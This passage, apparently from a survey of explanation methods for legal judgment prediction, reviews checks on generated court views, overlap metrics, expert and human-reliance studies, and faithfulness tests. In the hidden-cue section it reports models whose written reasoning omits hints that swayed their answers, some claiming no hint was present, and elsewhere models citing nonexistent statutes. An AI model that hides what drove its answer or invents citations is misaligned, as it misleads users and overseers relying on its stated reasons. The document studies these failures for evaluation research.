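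## What can a reader check in a generated explanation?

A lawyer could spot the false claim of public danger in the burning-alcohol case without knowing why the model chose arson. Readers need only the explanation, the case file and the law to check a justification, so even an unfaithful explanation can be worth checking. To learn how the model decided, they would need experiments on the model.

### Four checks on one case

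Suppose a model correctly labels the café case as robbery but makes one mistake in its explanation. The table lists four such mistakes and shows how a lawyer could find each one.

| What the lawyer checks | Mistake in the explanation | How the lawyer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "He punched the owner and a waiter." | The file mentions no attack on a waiter |
| The citation | "Under Article 600 of the Criminal Law, this is robbery." | The law has no Article 600 |
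| Whether the rule fits the label | "Under Article 234, this is robbery." | Article 234 is about intentional injury |
| The sentence | "Robbery under Article 263: two years in prison." | The basic range is three to ten years |

A program can check whether a cited article exists and whether the sentence falls within the range that article allows. Checking the explanation's facts against the case file takes more judgment, because the file may describe the same event in other words.

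*TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested language models on Taiwanese law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best at predicting judgments but had an error rate of 24% on statutes, which the paper attributes to a tendency to cite statutes that don't exist. Nearly all the models also missed the accepted range on at least one sentencing measure. Two models trained on Taiwanese text cited statutes much more accurately, probably because they had memorised court judgments.

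*From Process to Evidence* (2026) collects figures on legal research. In earlier tests, general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. Newer models probably do better, but a database of incidents in which AI invented material such as court cases had more than 2,293 entries by mid-2026.

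An explanation can pass all four checks and still support the wrong label. Suppose the café file contains statements from the laptop's owner and a waiter. The owner says that the man threw the punches to get away. The waiter says that the man handed back the laptop and the owner let go of him, and that the two then argued and the man threw the punches. The model generates this explanation: "The defendant secretly took a laptop and, when its owner caught him, punched the owner twice to escape. Under Articles 263 and 269, this constitutes robbery. The sentence is four years."

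The explanation passes the checks. The owner's statement supports the facts, both articles exist, Article 269 does lead to a robbery charge, and four years is within the range. But the checks cover only what the text contains, and the explanation leaves out the waiter's account. If the waiter is right, the man didn't use violence to keep the laptop or resist arrest, so Article 269 doesn't apply. To notice the omission, the lawyer has to read the whole file, which the explanation might have been expected to make unnecessary.

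*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a dispute over an insurance payment. Two explanations can both reach the conclusion that the court should dismiss the claim, even though only one addresses whether the accident met the policy's conditions. A score based only on the outcome rates them equally.

### Why overlap scores miss these errors

ROUGE-1 and BLEU-4 compare a generated court view's words and short word sequences with the court's own. Suppose the court wrote "The defendant negligently caused the death of another person." If a model writes "intentionally" instead of "negligently", it describes a different crime, but eight of its nine words match, so it scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1 and 0.66 on BLEU-4. "Through carelessness, he killed a man" has the right meaning but scores zero on both.

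The longer the text, the less a single wrong word lowers its overlap scores. In a court view of 148 words, the average length in Huang and colleagues' data, changing one word in the middle lowers ROUGE-1 only to 0.99 and BLEU-4 to 0.98. An invented article number or a penalty outside the legal range would lower the scores by about the same amount.

*Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) notes that ROUGE measures how complete a text is, or how much of it is relevant, but not whether it is correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) adds that overlap scores can unfairly penalise paraphrases.

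Overlap scores may also be a poor measure of general quality. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), two lawyers rated generated summaries of Swiss judgments. Their ratings correlated only weakly with ROUGE and a related score, at 0.14 to 0.26 (where 1 is a perfect correlation).

### What expert ratings add

Experts can judge whether an explanation's reasons make sense, which word counts don't measure. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024), three legal experts rated 25 explanations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for judgments of India's Supreme Court. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on clarity (how coherent and easy to follow the reasons were) and linking (how well the reasons led to the outcome).

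When the model received only the facts of the case, its explanations averaged 3.13 for clarity and 3.66 for linking. When it also received the statutes, precedents, lower-court rulings and arguments, and an instruction to think step by step, the scores rose to 3.73 and 4.27. The experts agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.64 for clarity and 0.70 for linking, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

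Each score may be an average of only 15 ratings. All the averages are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if three experts each rated five explanations. If so, the improvement in clarity is nine points in total across 15 ratings.

A linking score is a useful addition to the four checks because an explanation can cite the right law and still argue for the opposite outcome. But a well-linked explanation can still support a wrong prediction. With the fullest prompt, the model's F1 score for predicting the outcome was only 0.74, so some of them probably did. Neither rating measures whether the facts are true or the citations are real.

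Ratings also depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a layperson, while an expert notices the flawed reasoning behind them. Even experts disagree a good deal with one another. In an experiment cited in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

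### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (January 2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal tested whether extracted rationales gave a lawyer good grounds for a predicted outcome. They trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC looks for a small set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept alone and changes it when removed. ISR scores words in several ways, including LIME and attention, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

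For comparison, a legal expert marked passages in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. This expert knew that the court had found a violation in each case. A second expert then read 30 documents, each containing only the passages that MaRC, ISR or the first expert had selected from one case. The second expert judged whether the passages in each document supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that there had been one.

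ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or pieces of dates and section numbers. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. The expert's passages had 3,959 tokens in total, fewer than MaRC's 5,183, so they weren't better just because they contained more text.

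MaRC had nevertheless done well on the automatic tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.78 on comprehensiveness, against 0.45 for randomly chosen words, and 0.61 on sufficiency, against 0.25. Higher is better in this version of both measures. The passages evidently mattered to the classifier, but the expert seldom found a legal reason in them.

The disagreement in the title is between an expert and two extraction methods, not between experts. Only one person judged the 30 documents, which came from ten cases, so the exact failure counts could easily change with another judge. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) had two human-rights lawyers highlight the facts relevant to each alleged violation in 40 cases from the same court. The lawyers' agreement was low, with a mean kappa of 0.24. Much of their disagreement seemed to come from missing legal context, such as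 which part of the fair-trial article was at issue.

The extraction methods' settings may also have contributed. Namazov and colleagues let ISR select passages as short as five tokens. If the method had been required to return whole sentences, the passages would at least have been readable.

Written explanations don't have this problem, since language models rarely produce broken sentences. But they can still score well on a test of what influenced the classifier without giving a legal reason for the outcome. The expert's two questions, whether the reasons support the label and whether they are enough to reach it, also apply to a generated court view. A missing reason may even be harder to notice in fluent writing than in a fragment like "stated that, based", which is obviously broken.

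Expert time is expensive, so Namazov and colleagues also used three language models to judge the 30 documents. Without worked examples, Llama 3.1 agreed most closely with the expert on sufficiency, with a kappa of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma 2 scored −0.03. Giving Llama examples of the expert's judgments lowered its kappa to 0.30.

Model judges have done better in other studies. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 generated appeal judgments, and a model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.45 to 0.77, depending on the quality rated. Nagl and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to grade answers to exam-style German cases, and its grades correlated with human grades at 0.76. It was newer than the models in the human-rights study, and it also had a detailed marking scheme and an expert's solution to compare against. A lawyer with a new case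 has no such solution, so these results are more relevant to evaluating systems in research than to checking explanations in practice.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong labels?

The best evidence comes from experiments that give people a model's answer with or without an explanation. Three of them, published in 2025 and 2026, included a large share of wrong answers by design. The table shows how often people accepted correct answers and caught wrong ones, first without an explanation and then with one.

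The first row comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the second from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), and the third from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | People compared | Followed a correct answer | Caught a wrong answer |
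|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no factual questions | 308, each seeing both versions | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Maths, physics and chemistry exam problems | 25 in each group | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
| Logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test | 20 in each group | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept correct answers in all three experiments. They made people slightly worse at catching wrong answers in two experiments and much better in the third.

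The factual questions were deliberately obscure, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An explanation also made people less curious. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation.

Links to sources worked better. When answers had no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased agreement with correct ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and these may have differed from the rest in other ways.

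Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase false trust, but their figures only partly support this. The fall from 45.8% to 42.0% is about four judgments out of 100. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% among those who saw a one-sided one. The explanations led people to accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was larger for correct answers.

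They also tested explanations that argued both for and against the model's answer. People who saw these caught 53.1% of wrong answers and followed 67.7% of correct ones, both better than without an explanation. In the café case, such an explanation might have mentioned the waiter's statement.

The LSAT result is the main evidence that written explanations can help people find errors. Participants who saw the model's explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The model answered 60% correctly. Explanations written by experts helped less. Participants who saw them answered 55.5% of questions correctly and corrected 36.2% of the model's errors. Catching an error was harder here than in the other two experiments because participants had to pick the right option as well as reject the wrong one.

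The gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant, but the gain in catching errors is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for both, to the last decimal, which looks like a copying mistake. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, and then saw a text or heat map explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but only the explanation made them more confident. In another experiment, with 20 people in each group, those who read written explanations corrected 16.2% of the model's errors and those who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%, but the difference was not statistically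 significant.

The results are probably mixed partly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, while a reader has to look up an obscure fact to check it. A court view falls somewhere in between, because the lawyer has the statute and the file but must open them to check the explanation. Most participants in the factual experiment didn't click on a single source. None of these experiments asked lawyers to find errors in generated court views, so it is uncertain which result would apply.

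Persuasive arguments may sway people even on a subject they know well, such as common sense. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by language models raised the ratings when they favoured an answer and lowered them when they opposed it.

### Useful explanations and legally sound ones

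Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations partly by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They would treat an explanation as an argument for a person to weigh. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They suggest testing actionability by comparing people's accuracy, time and workload with and without explanations, but they report no such experiment.

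They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that explanations by language models are "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". Whether faithfulness matters seems to depend on the action. A lawyer can look up a cited article regardless of why the model mentioned it. But a developer who tries to fix a wrong prediction by correcting the stated reason will fail if that reason had no effect on the label.

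Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, set a more specific standard for law. They argue that, for most users, an explanation must be grounded in law, concern a future judgment, and have passed a suitable test of whether its reasoning is sound. They knew of no system that met all three conditions. People without a lawyer need legal reasons to make sense of a prediction and, if a system ever replaced a judge, to challenge its decision. For lawyers, such reasons are desirable but not essential, because lawyers should give clients their own explanation.

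Models that write court views come closest to grounding their explanations in law, since they cite articles and apply them to the facts. They generally fail the test of predicting future judgments, because their facts come from judgments already written. Of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, only 12 used suitable information from before the decision. In one comparison they cite, a model for the European Court of Human Rights had an F1 score of 0.92 with facts from final judgments and 0.64 with facts available beforehand. Nigam and colleagues also extracted their facts from finished judgments, though they describe their scenario as realistic.

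The café file with two witnesses shows why this matters for explanations as well as labels. A published judgment normally says which witness the court believed, so training on judgments gives a model little training in explaining cases where the witnesses' credibility is still in dispute.

Usefulness and soundness can also pull in different directions. Suppose the rates from the factual experiment held for a model that is right with probability a. Adding an explanation would then change the average accuracy of the people using it by

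0.110a − 0.046(1 − a)

This is positive whenever the model is right more than about 29% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise by about nine percentage points, though they would catch fewer of its errors. These explanations would therefore score well on a test of actionability based on average accuracy. Medvedeva and McBride would still want to know whether the reasoning was sound, which matters most to a defendant whose case is among the 10% that the model gets wrong. Researchers testing usefulness could account for this by reporting separately how often people catch wrong labels.

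## Does the explanation reflect how the label was reached?

A court view can pass every check a lawyer makes and still misstate why the model chose the charge. To test for this, researchers change the input, the explanation or the law in question and observe the effect on the output. Such a test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing it rules out only one kind of fault.

### Are the label and the explanation connected?

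The joint loss allows a model to learn labeling and explaining as unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested their label-first T5 models for this in two ways.

A test called robustness equivalence adds random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the noise disrupts the label at a level that leaves the explanation intact, or the reverse, the model probably produces them separately. One question asked what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. With noise of variance 15, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it produced neither a usable label nor a reason. Results for the other questions in that dataset were similar. Accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and the quality of the explanations was lowest at 20.

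The other test, feature-importance agreement, compares which input words matter to the label and which matter to the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change in each word's representation would affect the label and, separately, the explanation. They then masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most to the explanation and retrained the model on what was left. Label accuracy fell further than when they masked random words. Likewise, masking the words that mattered most to the label worsened the explanations more than random masking did.

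The T5 models passed both tests, which Wiegreffe and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Two unconnected programs, one that predicts charges and one that writes court views, could pass the masking test. Both need the punches in the café case, so masking the punches would hurt both, but the court view would explain nothing about the program that chose the charge. The noise test has a similar weakness, because noise that ruins a shared encoder's summary also ruins everything the model builds on it. Passing therefore shows that the explanation draws on much the same facts as the label, but not whether it accurately describes how the model used them.

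### What a pipeline guarantees

In a pipeline, the explanation shows how the second model reaches the label, but not necessarily why the first model chose it. Researchers have called such designs faithful by construction because the second model reads only the explanation, so the label has to come from it. But the first model must choose a label, at least implicitly, before it can write an explanation supporting it, and nothing in the pipeline explains that choice. In the café case, the first model might choose robbery because the arrest came "the next day", then write an explanation that gives other reasons. The second model would output "robbery" based on that explanation, even though it misstates why the first model chose the label.

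A pipeline's explanations are also worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict labels from human explanations alone, then tested it on generated ones. On the earlier version of the common-sense questions, it found the right answer from 62.0% of the label-first model's explanations and 53.5% of those by the pipeline's first model, which had never learned the labels. The gap was about eight points on the later version and just over one on inference. Part of the gap may exist because a model that has just written an answer tends to repeat it in the explanation. Even so, a pipeline is less accurate and produces worse explanations, and its guarantee covers only its last step.

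### Hidden cues

In a hidden-cue test, the researcher adds an irrelevant detail to the input that pushes the model towards an answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. In the café case, the cue could be a line at the top of the file reading "Archive folder: robbery". If that line changes the label from "theft" to "robbery" and the explanation discusses only the punches, the explanation has left out a cause of the label.

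Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that adding a hint, meaning text that suggests a particular answer, significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. Researchers later found the same thing in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although it had affected their answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as finding that reasoning models seldom revealed a hint, even when it had clearly influenced them.

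Tapwal and colleagues tested language models that act as judges. Each judge picked the better of two summaries and explained its choice, which makes it a kind of classifier. One summary came from a language model and the other from an older program that extracts sentences. The judges saw the same two texts with no source labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with an official-looking badge that carried no information. The labels and badges substantially affected the verdicts and the reasons. One measure tracks how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, to identify judges that give new reasons for the same decision.

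Tapwal and colleagues treat a judge as reliable if neither its verdicts nor its explanations change with the cues. That is a sensible goal for a judge, but it differs from faithfulness. If a cue does affect the verdict, a faithful explanation must include that influence, so it must change with the cue. A judge that ignores the cues completely could still give reasons that played no part in its verdict.

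Hidden-cue tests face two further objections. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right in some cases. If the punches and the folder name both pushed the model towards robbery, an explanation that cites only the punches is incomplete but true. Mayne and colleagues object that the test depends on the cue changing the model's answer. This happens less and less with newer models, so the test has less to detect, whether or not their explanations have become more faithful.

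Because the cue is in the input, the test works equally well on a label-first classifier. The failure rates found in reasoning models may not apply to classifiers, but a classifier trained on court views is unlikely to do better, because its training text contains no examples of a court admitting that it convicted someone because of the name on a folder.

### Editing the explanation

When the explanation comes before the label, researchers can edit it and see whether the label changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning per answer.

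Researchers cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gave the same answer as it did after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences had made no difference. They also replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue. In one problem, the model had to find what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. The model then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so its answer depended on the written steps.

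The table shows five of the eight sets. The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
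| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer regardless of the reasoning. It relied on the reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly without any. On logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

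Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that the wording carries hidden information. Larger models relied less on their reasoning in most tasks, perhaps because they could already answer without it.

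An explanation can be true even if the answer doesn't depend on it. A model might settle on "robbery" after one sentence because of the punches, then write truthfully about the punches. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and argue only that there is less reason to trust text that had no effect on the answer. A label can also depend entirely on written reasoning that omits whatever led the model to write it.

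*Cited But Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) summarises several newer experiments that support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models' reasoning on seven benchmarks and found that the answer in a model's internal state matched the answer in its text at only 61.9% of the steps. Scalena and colleagues (2026) found that once a model has settled on an answer, the rest of its reasoning often has little effect on that answer's probability. When Somov and colleagues (2026) altered an intermediate result in the output of twelve models, the final predictions often did not change with it.

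These findings concern only reasoning written before the answer. A label-first classifier writes the charge before the court view, so editing the court view cannot change the charge. The test would show no dependence in every case, whether or not the explanation is true. Researchers can instead edit an earlier label, as Huang and colleagues did when they corrected the article in the burning-alcohol case.

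### Swapping the law

Legal explanations name the law on which a decision is supposed to rest. In October 2026, Sadhu and colleagues published a direct test of whether the decision depends on it. They kept the facts of each case fixed, changed the legal authority, and compared the verdicts. They used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, though not every model on every benchmark, and about 30 cases per comparison. The four benchmarks were:

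- **ECHR.** The model decides whether the facts violate one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as Article 8 on private and family life. It then decides the same question for another article, such as Article 3 on torture and inhuman treatment.
- **SCOTUS.** The model decides whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to one area of law, such as criminal procedure, and then whether it belongs to another, such as economic activity.
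- **ContractNLI.** The model decides whether a confidentiality agreement contains one obligation, and then another.
- **CaseHOLD.** A passage cites a precedent, but the rule it stands for is missing, and the model picks the rule from five options. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe".

Sadhu and colleagues prompted the models to reason first, name the authority they relied on, and then give a verdict. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. The verdict changed with the authority much less often, in 0% to 21.7% of cases on CaseHOLD, 43.3% to 50.0% on ContractNLI, and 30.0% to 76.7% on ECHR and SCOTUS. The researchers conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

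An unchanged verdict can be correct, however. If a model were asked whether the man in the café file committed arson, and then whether he committed forgery, the right answer would be "no" both times. On CaseHOLD, the right answer never changes, because the missing rule is the same whatever name the precedent has. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the passage may be enough to identify the rule. The low CaseHOLD figures therefore show that the models could do without the name, and a good lawyer might not need it either.

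To deal with this, the researchers looked separately at cases where the two questions have different right answers. The table shows how often the verdict changed in the original samples and in these cases for the five models they tested this way on all three benchmarks.

| Model (parameters) | ECHR: all | ECHR: answers differ | SCOTUS: all | SCOTUS: answers differ | ContractNLI: all | ContractNLI: answers differ |
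|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 33.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 31.0% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 58.6% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 40.7% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 36.7% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

A model that always answered correctly would change its verdict in every one of the selected cases. None came close. But ordinary mistakes also lower the rate, even in a model that pays full attention to the law. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its mistakes on the two questions are independent. Its verdict changes when it gets both right or both wrong, so the expected rate is

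a² + (1 − a)²

For a model that is right 75% of the time, the expected rate is 62.5%. On ContractNLI, the models' accuracy of 58% to 77% gives expected rates of about 51% to 64%, almost exactly what the table shows. The models' mistakes are enough to explain these results, which give no evidence that the models ignored the contract clause. On ECHR and SCOTUS, all ten results are below the expected rate, some far below. The smaller Qwen3 model was right in 88.9% of its original ECHR cases, which implies a rate of about 80%, but its verdict changed in only 48.1%. The calculation is rough because the models may have been less accurate on the substituted question, but it still leaves a real gap on the two court benchmarks.

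Some of the changes may have been noise. Rewording the ECHR question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues also substituted an invented legal authority, which altered 10.0% to 51.7% of ECHR verdicts. They treat this as another measure of instability, which is doubtful because half of the original cases were real violations. A model that correctly found no violation of a non-existent article would therefore change its verdict about half the time.

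They also used each model's internal state to estimate when it had settled on a verdict, and checked whether it named the authority again from that point on. How often a model did so had little relation to how often its verdict changed. On SCOTUS, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its verdict most often, in 76.7% of cases, but named the authority again in only 10.0%. A reader can therefore learn very little about whether an article mattered by counting how often a text mentions it.

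The figures are imprecise because each comparison has 30 cases. The larger Qwen3 model's 31.0% on ECHR has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. A more basic problem is that swapping Article 8 for Article 3 also changes the question. A classifier that wrote no reasons could pass by reading the question properly, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the model reasoned from the article.

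The results apply only loosely to trained court-view classifiers. Six of the seven models were prompted general-purpose models. The seventh had extra training in legal reasoning, but the researchers had to reconstruct it from partial files. The prompt always supplied the legal authority, whereas a label-first classifier like that of Huang and colleagues selects its own article. The warning about citations probably does carry over, because a model can learn to open with the right article as a matter of form, and court views provide many examples of this.

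### Can an observer predict the model?

If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's outputs, a property researchers call simulatability. They can measure it by comparing how accurately an observer predicts the outputs with and without the explanation, but many explanations give the label away. Anyone who reads "his conduct constitutes robbery" can predict the label "robbery" without learning anything about the model.

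Hase and colleagues corrected for this in 2020. Their observer, itself a T5 model, predicts the label from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, they count it as leaking. They then work out the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

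LAS = ½ (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain across all 100 explanations is 17 points, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points because it weights the two groups equally.

Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions and about 97% of those for inference leak the answer. The table compares human explanations with those of three trained T5 systems. LAS is in percentage points, with margins of error up to 4.5 points.

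| Who wrote the explanation | Inference: observer's accuracy | Inference: LAS | Common sense: observer's accuracy | Common sense: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| T5, prompted with its own label | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| T5, prompted without the label | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| T5, one explanation per possible label | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

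The method in the second row is the closest to a label-first classifier. With its explanations, the observer predicted the label almost perfectly on the inference task and very well on the common-sense task. After the adjustment, the gain from the explanations was small on inference and absent on common sense. Explanations written without the label did worse, mainly because the non-leaking ones misled the observer.

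Leakage also affects how people rate explanations. When crowd workers rated the explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Court views usually name the crime, so high ratings from readers would be weak evidence that the reasons in them are informative.

LAS is also limited because the observer predicts the same label that the explanation accompanies, so an invented reason can help as much as a true one if it points to that label. A harder test is whether the explanation helps the observer predict what the model does on a different case.

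Mayne and colleagues use that harder test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026. The two cases are real records, such as the descriptions of two heart patients, that differ in one or two features. Because the observer sees the model's answer to the first case with or without the explanation, an explanation gains nothing by repeating it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

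simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, 8 of the 30 points of error have been removed, a normalised gain of 27%. Across the 18 models, explanations improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives the normalised gains of 11% to 37% mentioned earlier. The normalised gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

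Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score for one Qwen3 model by asking it the same questions many times. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, whereas the explanations achieved 35.6%.

### Does predictive value amount to faithfulness?

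Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. But an explanation could also help by pointing out which facts usually matter in heart disease, whether or not the model used them, so a helpful explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families. For GPT-5, the normalised gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For Gemma 3, the gains were 35.0% and 33.2%. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings that an outside observer lacks.

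The difference is consistent but small, with 88% to 95% of the benefit remaining when a different model wrote the explanation. Most of the gain therefore doesn't show whether a model reports its own reasons or describes sensible reasons for the answer. The shared benefit could still come from accurate explanations, because two models may well decide in the same way for the same reasons.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, May 2026) sets a stricter standard for language models that account for human decisions. It distinguishes predicting what people choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and explaining the choice, which requires evidence that the model's account tracks what actually produced the decision. Wang argues that the first two together fall short of explanation, because a system could predict well and then write a persuasive rationale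 that doesn't track what produced the decision.

Wang therefore asks researchers to state what the explanation is supposed to reflect, and to use evidence that a model would fail to produce if it were only telling a plausible story. Suppose a model attributes someone's choice between gambles to a dislike of losses. Researchers could present the same gambles as gains and see whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. They should also limit their conclusion to the kind of task they tested.

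Wang's argument applies directly to legal judgment prediction, where a human court makes the decision. Even if a model predicts the charge and writes a convincing court view, it hasn't shown why the court convicted. Applying the standard to the model's own decision extends Wang's argument, but the extension is natural, since a label-first classifier is designed to predict a label and then write an explanation for it.

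People's accounts of their own decisions are also unreliable, so one could object that Wang asks too much of models. Wang answers that psychologists test such accounts rather than simply believe them. Judges' accounts are unreliable too. A court view is the official justification for a decision and may leave out what led the judge to it, so a model that imitates court views learns from texts that may themselves be unfaithful.

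The experiments by Mayne and colleagues partly meet Wang's standard. They specify a target, which is the features of a case that affect the answer, and they compare each model with a rival narrator. The explanations narrowly beat that rival, which supports the claim that explanations carry some information about the model on average. It doesn't support relying on the explanation of a single case, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may give too little assurance where safety is critical. About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every observer, and these look like the others, so a defendant, who has only one case, couldn't tell whether its explanation was one of them.

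### When the explanation comes after the label

Mayne and colleagues varied at random whether a model answered or explained first, so their main results don't show whether the order matters. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two orders. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. Another language model saw the tested model's answer to one question and predicted the tested model's answer to the other. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

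| Explanation | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most affected the answer, found by altering the input | 9.9 to 16.9 |

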